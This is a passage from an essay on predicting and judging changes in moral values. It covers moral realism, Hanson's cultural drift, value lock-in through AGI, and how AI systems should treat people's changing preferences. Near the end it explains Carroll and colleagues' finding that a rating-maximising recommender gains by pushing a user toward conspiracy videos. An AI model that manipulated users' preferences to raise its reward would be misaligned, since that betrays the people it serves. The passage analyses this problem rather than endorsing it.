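People also forecast their own values when they marry, choose a career or sign instructions for their medical care in old age. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion", in which people expect to change less in the future than they have in the past. At every age they studied, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the previous ten.

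The method compares a forecast with a memory, and it may be the memory that is wrong. People who exaggerate how different they used to be would produce the same gap even if their forecasts were accurate. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* gives some reason to suspect this. British participants expected less change than they remembered, including in their basic values, but Chinese participants did not. The British participants felt further from their past selves and seem to have taken that distance as a sign of how much they had changed.

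Expecting no change can also be reasonable. Suppose Ruth knows that her rating of tradition will move by a point over the next decade, but not in which direction. Her best single forecast is today's rating, yet in ten years she will remember a change of a full point. Some people may also know roughly how adults develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but expected no further rise. Earlier research suggests that openness usually follows this pattern.

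Comparing people's expectations with panel data avoids relying on their memories. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* made this comparison and found that people nearly always underestimated how much personality traits change, but underestimated changes in self and identity much less often. Personality traits aren't values, so to test the illusion for values, researchers would need to ask people in a panel such as the Dutch one to predict their own ratings, then compare the predictions with their actual ratings ten years later.

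### A procedure for one norm

The steps below forecast the share of Americans who will tell Gallup in 2030 that suicide is morally acceptable.

1. Fix the exact question, population and date, and write down the latest figure. In 2025 it was about 20%, which is the no-change forecast.
2. Extend the trend in log-odds. Acceptance was 13% in 2001, so the trend gives 22% in 2030.
3. Check for differences between generations. Gallup finds that age groups hold similar views on suicide, so replacement adds almost nothing.
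4. Apply a theory if it covers the issue. An argument advantage of 0.18 gives 21%.
5. Take a middle figure, here 21%, and add a range based on past errors. Forecasts from argument advantage over three to eight years had typical errors of 3.9 to 5.4 points. Using the larger figure and assuming that errors follow a bell curve, the result should fall within 7 points of the forecast about 80% of the time, or between 14% and 28%.
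6. Look for events that could break the pattern, such as a new law on assisted dying, and widen the range if one is likely.
7. Publish the forecast before the poll, and afterwards compare its error with that of the no-change forecast.

The forecast range includes both a fall and a rise, so it gives little indication of the direction of change by 2030. It does imply that majority acceptance by then is very unlikely.

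## Judging whether a change is progress, drift or manipulation

Even if we could predict perfectly what Americans will accept in 2030, we would not know whether they will be right to accept it. Surveys show that people in Middletown came to value obedience less, but we need a standard to call that an improvement, and people most easily judge by the standards of their own time.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on Robin Hanson's recent work, quotes the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote almost 2,500 years ago that everyone believes their native customs are the best. Hanson argues in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that this bias is hard to correct because people whose deep values have changed won't want to change them back, whereas people with a false belief can often correct it through further experience.

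People would therefore approve of the present even if values had changed at random. In the earlier random walk, for example, a norm's strictness typically changes by one point a year. One person lives in year 0 and another in year 100, and each thinks their own year's norm is ideal. The table shows how far the norm typically is from each person's ideal.

| Year | Distance from the ideal of year 0 | Distance from the ideal of year 100 |
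|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 75 | 8.7 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 125 | 11.2 | 5 |

If people judge a century of changing values by the values of their own time, those living at its end will see improvement where those living at its start would have seen decline. A useful test for anyone who thinks history has been leading up to their own values is whether they also expect to like the values of 25 years from now.

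People's approval of a change is better evidence when they can defend the change by a standard they already held. Suppose a mother hits her son to make him honest, then finds that he has only become better at lying. If she stops, she can call that an improvement without having adopted any new value. A change in the standard itself is much harder to judge, as when people come to care less about honesty and more about kindness.

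### What variation implies about moral truth

Whether a society can be wrong about its own values depends partly on what moral claims are. *Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a whole society can be mistaken. *Relativists* think that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. On a simple version of that view, a society that gives up slavery was right by its old standards and is right by its new ones, and it has not improved in any further sense. Others treat moral judgements as attitudes, such as desires or disapproval, rather than beliefs.

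The philosopher John Mackie defended a fourth view, that people do intend to state objective moral facts but no such facts exist. His "argument from relativity", published in 1977, is roughly as follows.

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
2. People might differ because they perceive objective values, most of them badly, or because their codes reflect the ways of life they take part in.
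3. The second explanation is better. People approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, and not the other way round.
4. The variation therefore counts against objective values.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but thought they disagree because their evidence is inadequate. He also knew that reformers condemn the way of life they grew up in. He thought they are usually extending rules they already follow, for the sake of consistency.

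The third step doesn't establish the fourth. Whether or not moral facts exist, people could approve of monogamy because they practise it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Mackie's explanation shows at most that we don't need moral facts to explain the variation. To argue directly against realism, he would need a further premise, such as the philosopher David Wiggins's claim that people will tend to agree on a truth when conditions for finding it are good.

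### Enoch's replies

David Enoch defends a strong form of moral realism. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), he first rejects the crude argument that there is no truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks accepted it and people today reject it. The Greeks may simply have been wrong.

Enoch offers three replies to the more careful argument. Disagreement may not need a special explanation, because we should expect limited creatures to disagree about hard questions. Some of it disappears once we allow for different factual beliefs, as Duncker suggested. Enoch doesn't think this removes all of it, since teaching a Nazi that Jews feel pain would not have made him respect their rights. Realists can explain the rest by appealing to carelessness, lack of sympathy and, above all, self-interest.

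Enoch's example of self-interest is the claim by the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger that people in rich countries should give away nearly all their money to relieve famine. If they are right, almost everyone is behaving terribly, so almost everyone has a motive to think them wrong. Mathematicians rarely have so much at stake in a theorem, which would explain why they disagree less. He adds that moral views tend to match interests. It would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

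This explanation fits some of the changes described earlier better than others. A slaveholder gained from approving of slavery, but it is harder to say what most heterosexual Americans gained in 1973 by condemning same-sex relations, or lost by accepting them later. Enoch also grants that opponents of realism can accept everything he says about self-interest. He is only trying to show that realists can explain disagreement too.

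How much someone should change their mind because of moral disagreement therefore depends on how confident they were before. If the disagreement we see is twice as likely without moral facts as with them, someone who was 80% confident in realism should drop to 67%, and someone who was 50% confident should drop to 33%. Enoch thinks realism has strong independent support, because people can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others.

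In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues against realism on the grounds that we should expect a lot of moral disagreement if moral facts existed independently of our minds, but we find little. Sauer and Mackie can't both be right about what realism predicts, because if a lot of disagreement should lower our confidence in realism, finding little should raise it.

Disagreement between eras may be a bigger problem for moral knowledge than for moral truth. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if the way they formed the belief could not easily have led them to a false one. Someone who rejects slavery only because everyone around them does would have accepted it in ancient Athens by the same method, so on this view they don't know that slavery is wrong, even if their belief is true. A person who worked out an objection that would also have persuaded them in Athens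 has a better claim to know it.

### What people would agree on after reflection

Realists often reply that the disagreements we observe happen under poor conditions, and that people would converge if they were well informed and thought clearly. Michael Smith made convergence part of what moral claims mean. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that calling an act right in certain circumstances means, roughly, that we would all want people to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational. Derek Parfit thought that moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, but agreed that persistent disagreement under ideal conditions would be a serious problem.

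If reflection never brings people to agree, Smith would have to conclude that there are no moral facts of the kind he described. Parfit's truths might still exist, but we would have less reason to think that anyone had found them. Parfit was hopeful because religion had dominated moral thought for most of history, so people had reasoned about ethics without it for only a short time.

Convergence in this sense extends reflective endorsement, the fourth sense of "deep", from one person to everyone, and it is just as hard to test. Philosophers who have spent decades on the same arguments still disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right. A realist can always say that they haven't reflected enough, and unless someone specifies in advance how much reflection is enough, no disagreement could count against the prediction of convergence. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023),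 a doctoral dissertation, also criticises attempts to explain disputes away by claiming that both sides share the same values.

### Street's evolutionary challenge

If some deep values are universal because humans evolved to hold them, their universality may be weak evidence that they are correct. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay those who treat us well. Street then imagines creatures with the opposite judgements. Creatures who thought that kinship was a reason to harm someone, or that danger was a reason to do something, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help their offspring and those who have groomed them, so these tendencies are probably older than language.

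Realists must then say whether evolution is related to the moral truths they believe in, and Street thinks both answers fail. If there is no relation, evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if most of them were correct. If there is a relation, it must be that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. A parent who feels moved to feed a child will raise more children, whether or not it is true that children ought to be fed.

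Enoch (2010) answers with what he calls a pre-established harmony. If survival is at least somewhat good, then evolution, by pushing creatures towards survival, would also have pushed them towards roughly correct values, even if they never detected a moral fact. But Enoch has to assume that survival is good, and Street can ask how he knows this, since evolution would have led him to believe it whether or not it was true.

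Street concludes that moral truths depend on our evaluative attitudes, so there is no independent truth for those attitudes to miss. People can still be mistaken, because their judgements may conflict with what they would accept if all their values were consistent. On this view, parents' love for their children needs no independent moral truth to support it. But creatures who evolved differently could reflect just as carefully and reach different moral conclusions. Charles Darwin imagined that if people lived like hive bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

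The challenge applies most directly to basic tendencies. Street doubts that people inherit fully formed judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you", and thinks culture and upbringing mostly explain why some people accept them and others don't. Evolution may therefore explain why people everywhere favour their relatives, but not why Australians and Pakistanis have moved apart on obedience. She also says her argument depends on evolutionary claims that she calls speculative.

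### Whether liberalisation is progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history provides evidence for moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that values have become more liberal across human history, meaning roughly that people have come to treat one another more as equals and to oppose needless coercion and violence. He argues that sceptics who trace moral beliefs to genes, culture or emotion can't explain why so many changes went the same way. He thinks they did because liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering it.

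Wealth could also explain the trend. On Inglehart's theory, people who grow up secure care more about personal freedom, so each society would liberalise as it became rich, whether or not liberalism is true. Huemer could answer that security helps people think clearly about morality. We would then need evidence that secure people reason better about moral questions, beyond the fact that they reach liberal conclusions.

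Imitation is another rival explanation for changes in values. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson asked people in online polls to compare 16 possible causes of modern changes in values. Among the causes that loosened old values, respondents ranked loss of religious belief first and confidence in rational analysis second. Among those that gave change a direction, they ranked first a sense that traditional values no longer helped societies win. Hanson himself thinks that a few societies were clearly winning, so the rest copied whatever they thought had made those societies successful. The polls measure only what respondents found plausible, and he acknowledges that historians would have been better to ask.

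If values change because people copy winners, an illiberal country that became the richest and strongest in the world should attract imitators. If people are instead discovering a moral truth, poor and weak societies should also move towards it, including those with no powerful liberal country to imitate. Jackson and Medvedev found that values have diverged between countries, so the recent record is less uniform than Huemer's argument suggests.

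Strimling and colleagues' research on moral arguments gives Huemer some support. If opinions backed by arguments about harm and fairness tend to win, people are changing their views partly in response to reasons, not just copying each other. But finding fairness persuasive does not show that it matters independently of human minds. Street would say that people who evolved to cooperate would find it persuasive anyway.

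Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) gives an account of progress that doesn't depend on settling this. It deals mainly with inclusion, the extension of moral concern to foreigners, other races and animals. Some evolutionary writers had claimed that human nature sets narrow limits to such concern, because our ancestors lived in competing groups. Buchanan and Powell replied that people inherited a flexible psychology. In their view, people become hostile to outsiders who seem to bring violence, disease or competition for scarce resources, but can extend concern much further when those threats are low and institutions make cooperation safe.

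On this account, inclusive morality is fragile. A politician who convinces people that immigrants carry disease can produce the same hostility as a real epidemic. The theory predicts that people become less inclusive when threats rise and more inclusive when threats fall. Evidence that concern for outsiders grew just as fast in frightened societies as in secure ones would count against it. The theory does not explain why inclusion counts as progress. Buchanan and Powell can argue that exclusion usually rested on false beliefs about the people excluded, such as that they could not reason or feel as others do, and that correcting those beliefs is an improvement by nearly anyone's standard.

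### Hanson's argument that norms are drifting

Hanson is much more pessimistic about modern changes. He argues that selection among cultures has weakened, so shared norms are moving away from what helps a society last. He calls this *cultural drift*. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer quickly enough for its speed. His argument has five steps.

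1. Humans succeed by copying one another, and competition among whole cultures once removed norms that worked badly. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine and disease were common, and neighbours soon replaced a culture that went wrong.
2. Variety has since collapsed, first into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by elites across the world.
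3. Selection has weakened, because peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die.
4. Change has sped up. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival.
5. Shared norms therefore wander into forms that harm the societies that hold them. Low fertility is the clearest case.

Hanson thinks technology and business practices are exempt from this drift, because one firm can try something new without the rest of society, while a couple can't so easily change what everyone expects of parents. He also thinks some of the drift has a direction. As selection weakens, people may slide back towards the habits of their foraging ancestors, with more leisure and travel and less religion, war and self-control.

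**Past selection.** Joseph Henrich's argument that humans owe their success more to knowledge built up over many generations than to individual intelligence supports the first step. Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to that general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of his book. But knowledge can build up without whole cultures replacing one another. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that selection is not needed to explain why cultural practices become well adapted, since the way people learn and rework what they are taught can also refine them. *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006) points out that a practice can spread without helping anyone have children or even seeming worth having. Hatred of Jews also survived for a long time in some German towns, which suggests that past selection was less strict than Hanson supposes.

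Languages and local customs have disappeared, but Jackson and Medvedev's results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single world culture. Hanson could reply that their surveys covered whole populations, while he is describing elites, and that forty years of divergence is small next to three centuries of merging. Someone would have to measure the values of elites separately to settle this.

Selection against harmful norms has weakened as fewer societies collapse in war or famine, but Hanson's estimate of how much has very little support. It rests on guesses from five AI language models. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he asked them how much faster a healthy process would correct harmful norms than today's does. From a middle answer of about 5.5, he concluded that a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. He also describes nations copying winners, a kind of selection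 that continued well into the modern period, though countries that imitate a winner may copy habits that had nothing to do with its success.

Faster change is the best supported step, at least for the economy and for some norms, such as American views of same-sex relations. But without surveys from earlier centuries, nobody can say how much faster norms in general change now.

Birth rates have fallen in most rich societies during a time of plenty, which Hanson says doesn't happen to healthy biological species. But he also lists nine explanations in which old habits work badly in new conditions. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and pensions remove the need for children to provide in old age. Either could lower births without any drift in norms. Hanson replies that a healthy culture would have adjusted by now. The modest effect of soap operas on births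 in Brazil suggests that copying admired people also plays some part.

### From low fertility to decline

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Jewish Haredim, who he says double every twenty years, would dominate within a few centuries.

The projection depends heavily on the growth rate continuing. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years for three centuries would number about 13 billion. If it doubled every 30 years, it would reach about 410 million. A reader of *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suggests that such groups would change as they grew and that liberal branches would split off. A culture can also last by attracting people. Without newcomers, it needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its numbers level, but with 1.4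 it can still hold its size if one outsider joins for every two children born into it. Groups that keep their children away from outsiders would supply few such recruits, which is why Hanson pays attention to how insular they are.

The claim about innovation is also in dispute. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, who wrote one of the papers Hanson cites, says its results are not a forecast. It also quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

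### Why adaptive does not mean good

Even if every step of Hanson's argument were right, it would show that modern norms are unlikely to last, not that they are bad. A society might last longer by forcing girls to marry at fifteen, but most people who call that wrong don't mean that it lowers the birth rate. Hanson says that more poverty, war and disease might restore selection but would do severe harm, so he doesn't treat adaptiveness as the only thing that matters.

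*Our Big Oops* answers people who say they don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive. It argues that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs those descendants to exist. This is a good argument for caring about survival as a means to other goals, but it has little force for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or who would rather see a free society last two centuries than an oppressive one last ten.

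*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection would be working as it always has if the Amish replaced modern liberals. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things in their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. His argument therefore depends on what a person values. Someone who values open inquiry has a reason to want a culture of open inquiry to survive, but no reason to give up the inquiry to make that culture more adaptive.

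### Tests for manipulation

People can arrive at a better value through manipulation or a worse one through honest reasoning. So besides asking whether the new value is better, we can ask whether the person came to hold it legitimately. Three tests can help answer the second question.

One test is whether the change responds to reasons. A man who comes to support women's work because he learns what his neighbours really think should reconsider if he finds out he was misinformed about their views. If he would keep his new view whatever he learned, it rests on something other than the evidence. A second test is whether the person would accept how the change came about if they knew the full story. The third is whether someone designed the influence to serve their own ends rather than those of the person they influenced.

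Nazi schooling fails the first and third tests, since teachers spread falsehoods about Jews to serve the regime. It might pass the second, because a man who still believed at sixty what he had learned at ten could well be grateful to his teachers. People tend to approve of the values they have come to hold, so their acceptance of a change counts for more if they would also have given it beforehand, or if they give it after years away from the influence.

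The hardest cases to judge are those in which no one is influencing the person. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have.

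Suppose a woman grew up where universities refused women, and she says she never wanted to go. Nobody set out to change her mind, so her preference passes the third test. She is content with her life and may see nothing wrong with how she came to want it, so her preference may also pass the second. Whether it passes the first is less clear. She had a reason to stop wanting a degree, because wanting one would only have made her unhappy, but that reason has no bearing on whether a degree is worth having.

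Elster contrasted this with deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less because he thinks a simple life is better. He also suggested checking what happens when the options change. If the universities open and the woman soon wants to enrol, her earlier preference had probably adapted to the ban. If she still prefers her life as it is, that is some evidence that the preference was her own, though it isn't conclusive, because at sixty she may have built a life she would be sorry to disrupt.

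The check also guards against condescension, because an observer who assumes that every contented poor person has adapted to poverty can dismiss anything they say about their own lives. Rich people also adapt their preferences to their options. Someone who lived too far from the sea to learn to sail may not care for boats, and few would call that a sign of oppression.

### When the tests disagree

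Suppose a clothing factory opens in a town where few married women have jobs. Its owner pays for a radio serial about a seamstress who earns her own money, and the serial gives accurate figures for wages and hours. Leila, who had always put her husband's wishes first, listens for a year and comes to value her independence. She takes a job at the factory. When she later finds out who paid for the serial, she is annoyed, but she doesn't regret the change.

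Leila's new value seems to pass the first two tests. She would have reconsidered if the claims about wages had been false, and she accepts how the change came about. Her value fails the third test, because the owner wanted cheap labour and would have paid for the opposite message if that had been more profitable.

Rejecting the change on that ground alone would be a mistake. Teachers, campaigners and doctors also gain when people listen to them, and a bad motive doesn't make a true statement false. But the owner's motive is a good reason to look for what he left out. If one in ten seamstresses injures a hand each year and the serial never mentioned it, Leila responded to the reasons she had, but someone with an interest in her decision had chosen them.

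We can find out by giving Leila the injury figures and the names of other employers, then seeing what changes. If she leaves the factory for a safer job and still wants her own income, the owner misled her about his factory, but independence is a value she can defend for herself. If she stops caring about independence once the serial goes off the air, her interest in it probably came only from the serial.

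## Deciding which values to protect, and how

Someone who can defend a value, as Leila may be able to defend her independence, still has to decide whether to protect it from later change. They could protect a particular norm, a general value, or the process by which people revise both. For example, a factory owner in 1924 might leave money for a school and be able to attach one permanent condition to the gift.

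The owner could protect a norm by requiring pupils to obey their teachers without question. Decades later, the school could not teach children to defy an abusive teacher, even if the owner had wanted obedience only to keep children safe. He could protect a general value by requiring the school to serve the good of its pupils. That condition would never go out of date, but it rules out so little that the trustees could use it to defend almost any rules. He could protect a process by requiring parents to hear both sides and vote on the rules every ten years. Frightened parents might then vote to expel immigrants' children, or to hold no more votes.

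The owner could stop parents from abolishing the votes by making the chance to vote again a right that no vote can remove. So even someone who wants to leave every value open to revision has to make something permanent.

### A promise to a younger self

People can face the same choice about their own future. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and he wants her to think that he will have ceased to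 exist if he loses them.

Parfit supposes that the man changes his mind in middle age and tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. She may feel that he can't, because she made the promise to the young man. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that living by his view of personal identity might be far harder than he thinks. One difficulty is that if the young man no longer exists, someone else has inherited the estates, and the document gives away that person's land.

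The young man has a better argument that doesn't depend on who exists. He can predict that his values will change and why: owning land will give him a motive to keep it, which has no bearing on whether the peasants should have the land. A judge who owns shares in a company withdraws from its case for the same reason. In the German panels, people came to care more about others as they aged, so he has more reason to worry about inheriting the land than about growing older.

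One argument against the young man is that his older self may have learned something. Suppose that a neighbour gave away his land and moneylenders owned most of it within five years. The young man would have wanted to know that, and a wife who refused to listen would be protecting his document while harming the peasants. The older self also has to live with the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. Anyone who kept him writing would be serving an ambition he no longer had.

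The wife could consent if her husband gives a reason that would have moved him before he inherited, and refuse if he has only grown fond of the income. She would then protect his concern for the peasants rather than one plan for helping them. But she is not an ideal judge, because she would lose the estates too.

### Constitutions, separate communities and a fixed goal

Societies can entrench a rule by making it harder to change than ordinary law. An amendment to the United States Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block one. The 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. This makes it hard for a passing majority to abolish free speech, but entrenchment protects whatever the drafters could agree on. Until 1808, the Constitution forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves, and also forbade any amendment lifting this restriction.

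Entrenched words can also stay the same while values change. Since 1868, the Fourteenth Amendment has promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could separate black and white railway passengers without breaking that promise, but in 1954 it ruled that segregated schools did break it. The general value stayed in the text, but judges changed their view of which acts were consistent with it.

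A society that distrusts any single set of rules can let communities live by different ones, so that a value lost in one place may survive in another. Suppose each of ten communities has a 20% chance of giving up free inquiry within a century. If they change independently, the chance that all ten give it up is about one in ten million. If they all copy the same fashions, it could be close to 20%. But a community isolated enough to preserve a rare value can also preserve a cruel practice that the children born there did not choose.

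Robin Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, would set a fixed goal instead. Under a system he calls *futarchy*, people vote on how to measure success, and speculators bet on which policies would achieve it. To counter drift, the goal would have to lie far in the future. For example, a country might aim for a population of at least 50 million in 2200. If speculators put the chance of reaching it at 60% with a new child allowance and 50% without one, the government would introduce the allowance.

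Norms could then change freely as long as they served the goal. But a goal precise enough to bet on leaves out most of what people care about, and traders would favour forced marriage if they expected it to raise the population. Voters could forbid that, but they would be using today's values to restrict a goal meant to correct them. If voters could change the goal by an ordinary vote, drift in their values would eventually change it too.

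### How values could be locked in

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill warned of it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hanson quotes much of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

MacAskill thinks many moral changes were contingent, meaning history could easily have gone another way. A culture can spread because it wins wars, attracts migrants, has more children or copes better with a new environment, and none of these shows that its values are better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might end this competition. Rulers could give their own goals to AI agents and keep copying those agents onto new machines. If one set of values came to dominate the world, no rival would be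 left to displace it.

He concludes that people should make as much moral progress as they can before any lock-in. Ideally, they would spend a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, safe from catastrophe and debating what a good society would be. Until then he would protect free speech, encourage political experiments and perhaps stop any single country from becoming too populous. He recognises a "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The school's founder faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

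Hanson objects that a long life does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations outlive their founders, yet their values often change greatly. He also thinks that any authority strong enough to impose a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in values.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a later essay by MacAskill, describes how an institution could avoid changing over time as institutions usually do. A dominant power could write a constitution, build an AGI to enforce it, and store copies of the original AGI. As the working versions learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether those versions still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them how to interpret the US Constitution.

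This would help against the gradual corruption that Hanson describes in firms and nations. But the original AGI would still have to apply old words to new cases, as judges did with the Fourteenth Amendment. The plan also assumes that its designers could give an AGI exactly the goal they wanted and that no rival could defeat them.

New technology might also remove the ordinary causes of change in values. People might stop dying, choose their children's preferences, or alter their own minds so that no argument could persuade them. For example, generational replacement accounted for over a third of the rise in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations. If parents had designed their children to share their views, that part of the rise would not have happened.

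### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people would probably still disagree after a long reflection, which would make the reflection less useful. People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure a disease, but with almost unlimited resources they would build very different worlds.

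Forethought compares people today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but they will end up far apart if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions. The comparison assumes that reflection would take people's values in different directions. If reflection mostly leads people to discover mistakes in what they believe, their values may converge instead. Researchers could test the early stages of reflection by giving people in several countries the same evidence and arguments over a year and checking whether their rankings of values become more similar.

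Moral truths would not guarantee agreement in practice. Forethought argues that if such truths exist, they may seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, many questions, such as which kinds of experience are best, would have no common answer for people to find. Forethought therefore puts more hope in bargaining. For example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to those who want as much happiness as possible.

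Leaving values unprotected is not automatically the cautious choice, because competition could shape the future in ways that nobody chose, even if nearly everyone shared the same values. This is close to Hanson's worry about drift. Let *p* be the chance that a society's present value is right, by the standard its members would accept on reflection. Let *c* be the chance that later revision would correct the value if it is wrong, and *d* the chance that revision would lose it if it is right. Fixing the value gives a chance *p* of ending up with the right one, while leaving it open gives p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. Leaving it open is therefore better when

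(1 − p) × c > p × d

Someone who is 80% sure of a value, and who thinks revision would correct an error half the time, should leave it open to revision unless the chance that revision would discard a correct value is above 12.5%. For someone who is 99% sure, the limit falls to about 0.5%. MacAskill hopes that free debate would make errors likely to be corrected, whereas Hanson thinks the chance of losing correct values is high and doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. By this calculation, the surer people feel of a value, the stronger the case for locking it in. That is a reason for caution, because many slaveholders in ancient Athens probably felt sure of their values too.

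### Acting on what people would want

Designers of AI systems face the same choice, because a system that acts for people must follow some version of their values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early goal for what he called Friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge, rather than follow today's preferences or a fixed list.

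The proposal is an attempt to build reflective endorsement into a machine. For instance, if a parent hits a child to make him honest, but the hitting only makes him a better liar, the machine would help the parent teach honesty but would not help with the hitting.

Protecting what people would want after reflection works only if each person's reflective wishes are coherent. A mother might end up favouring obedience if she thought about safety first, but independence if she thought about creativity first. There would then be no single answer to what she would want after reflection, and a designer who chose the order of the arguments would be choosing her values.

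People also have to want the same things after reflection, and sharing a list of values is not enough. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Lena would rank three values like this after unlimited reflection.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Security | Freedom | Equality |
| Tom | Freedom | Equality | Security |
| Lena | Equality | Security | Freedom |

Two of the three put security above freedom, two put freedom above equality, and two put equality above security. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking, even though all three hold the same values. There is much better evidence that societies approve of the same things than that they would rank them the same way. An AI that acted only where people's reflective wishes agreed might still cure diseases, but it might have no instructions about how strict parents should be.

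### Systems that can change the people they learn from

Most AI training treats people's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead use a mathematical model in which a person can have several sets of preferences, and the AI's actions can affect which set the person has.

Suppose a video service shows Bob either news or conspiracy videos on each of two days. At first he would rate news 5 and conspiracy videos 2. After a day of conspiracy videos, he would rate them 10 and news 1.

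| Whose ratings count | News on both days | Conspiracy videos on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Bob's original ratings throughout | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Bob's changed ratings throughout | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A service that maximises the total of Bob's daily ratings will show him conspiracy videos, because it loses 3 points on the first day but gains 5 on the second. This can happen even if nobody at the company intended to change him. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so there is a net gain only from the third step. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will gain by changing a person if the change would raise that person's average rating in the long run.

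Planning only one day ahead would protect Bob, but the system would then ignore later effects, such as the loss of viewers' trust after they watch clickbait that they rate highly today. Using Bob's original ratings is not a general solution either. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the service would keep him one, and would try to win him back if he began to have doubts. Like the Russian in middle age, he would be bound by his earlier values, but he would have no wife he could persuade to release him.

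Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose preferences the AI serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the person miserable |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
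| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person's | Someone has to choose the version |
| All possible versions, none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

These examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics alone may not settle which influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob's second choice is string quartets, which bore him on the first day and delight him on the second. The numbers are the same, but many people would now call the service a good music teacher. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know how his taste changed, which the tests for manipulation examine.

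### Telling moral change from noise

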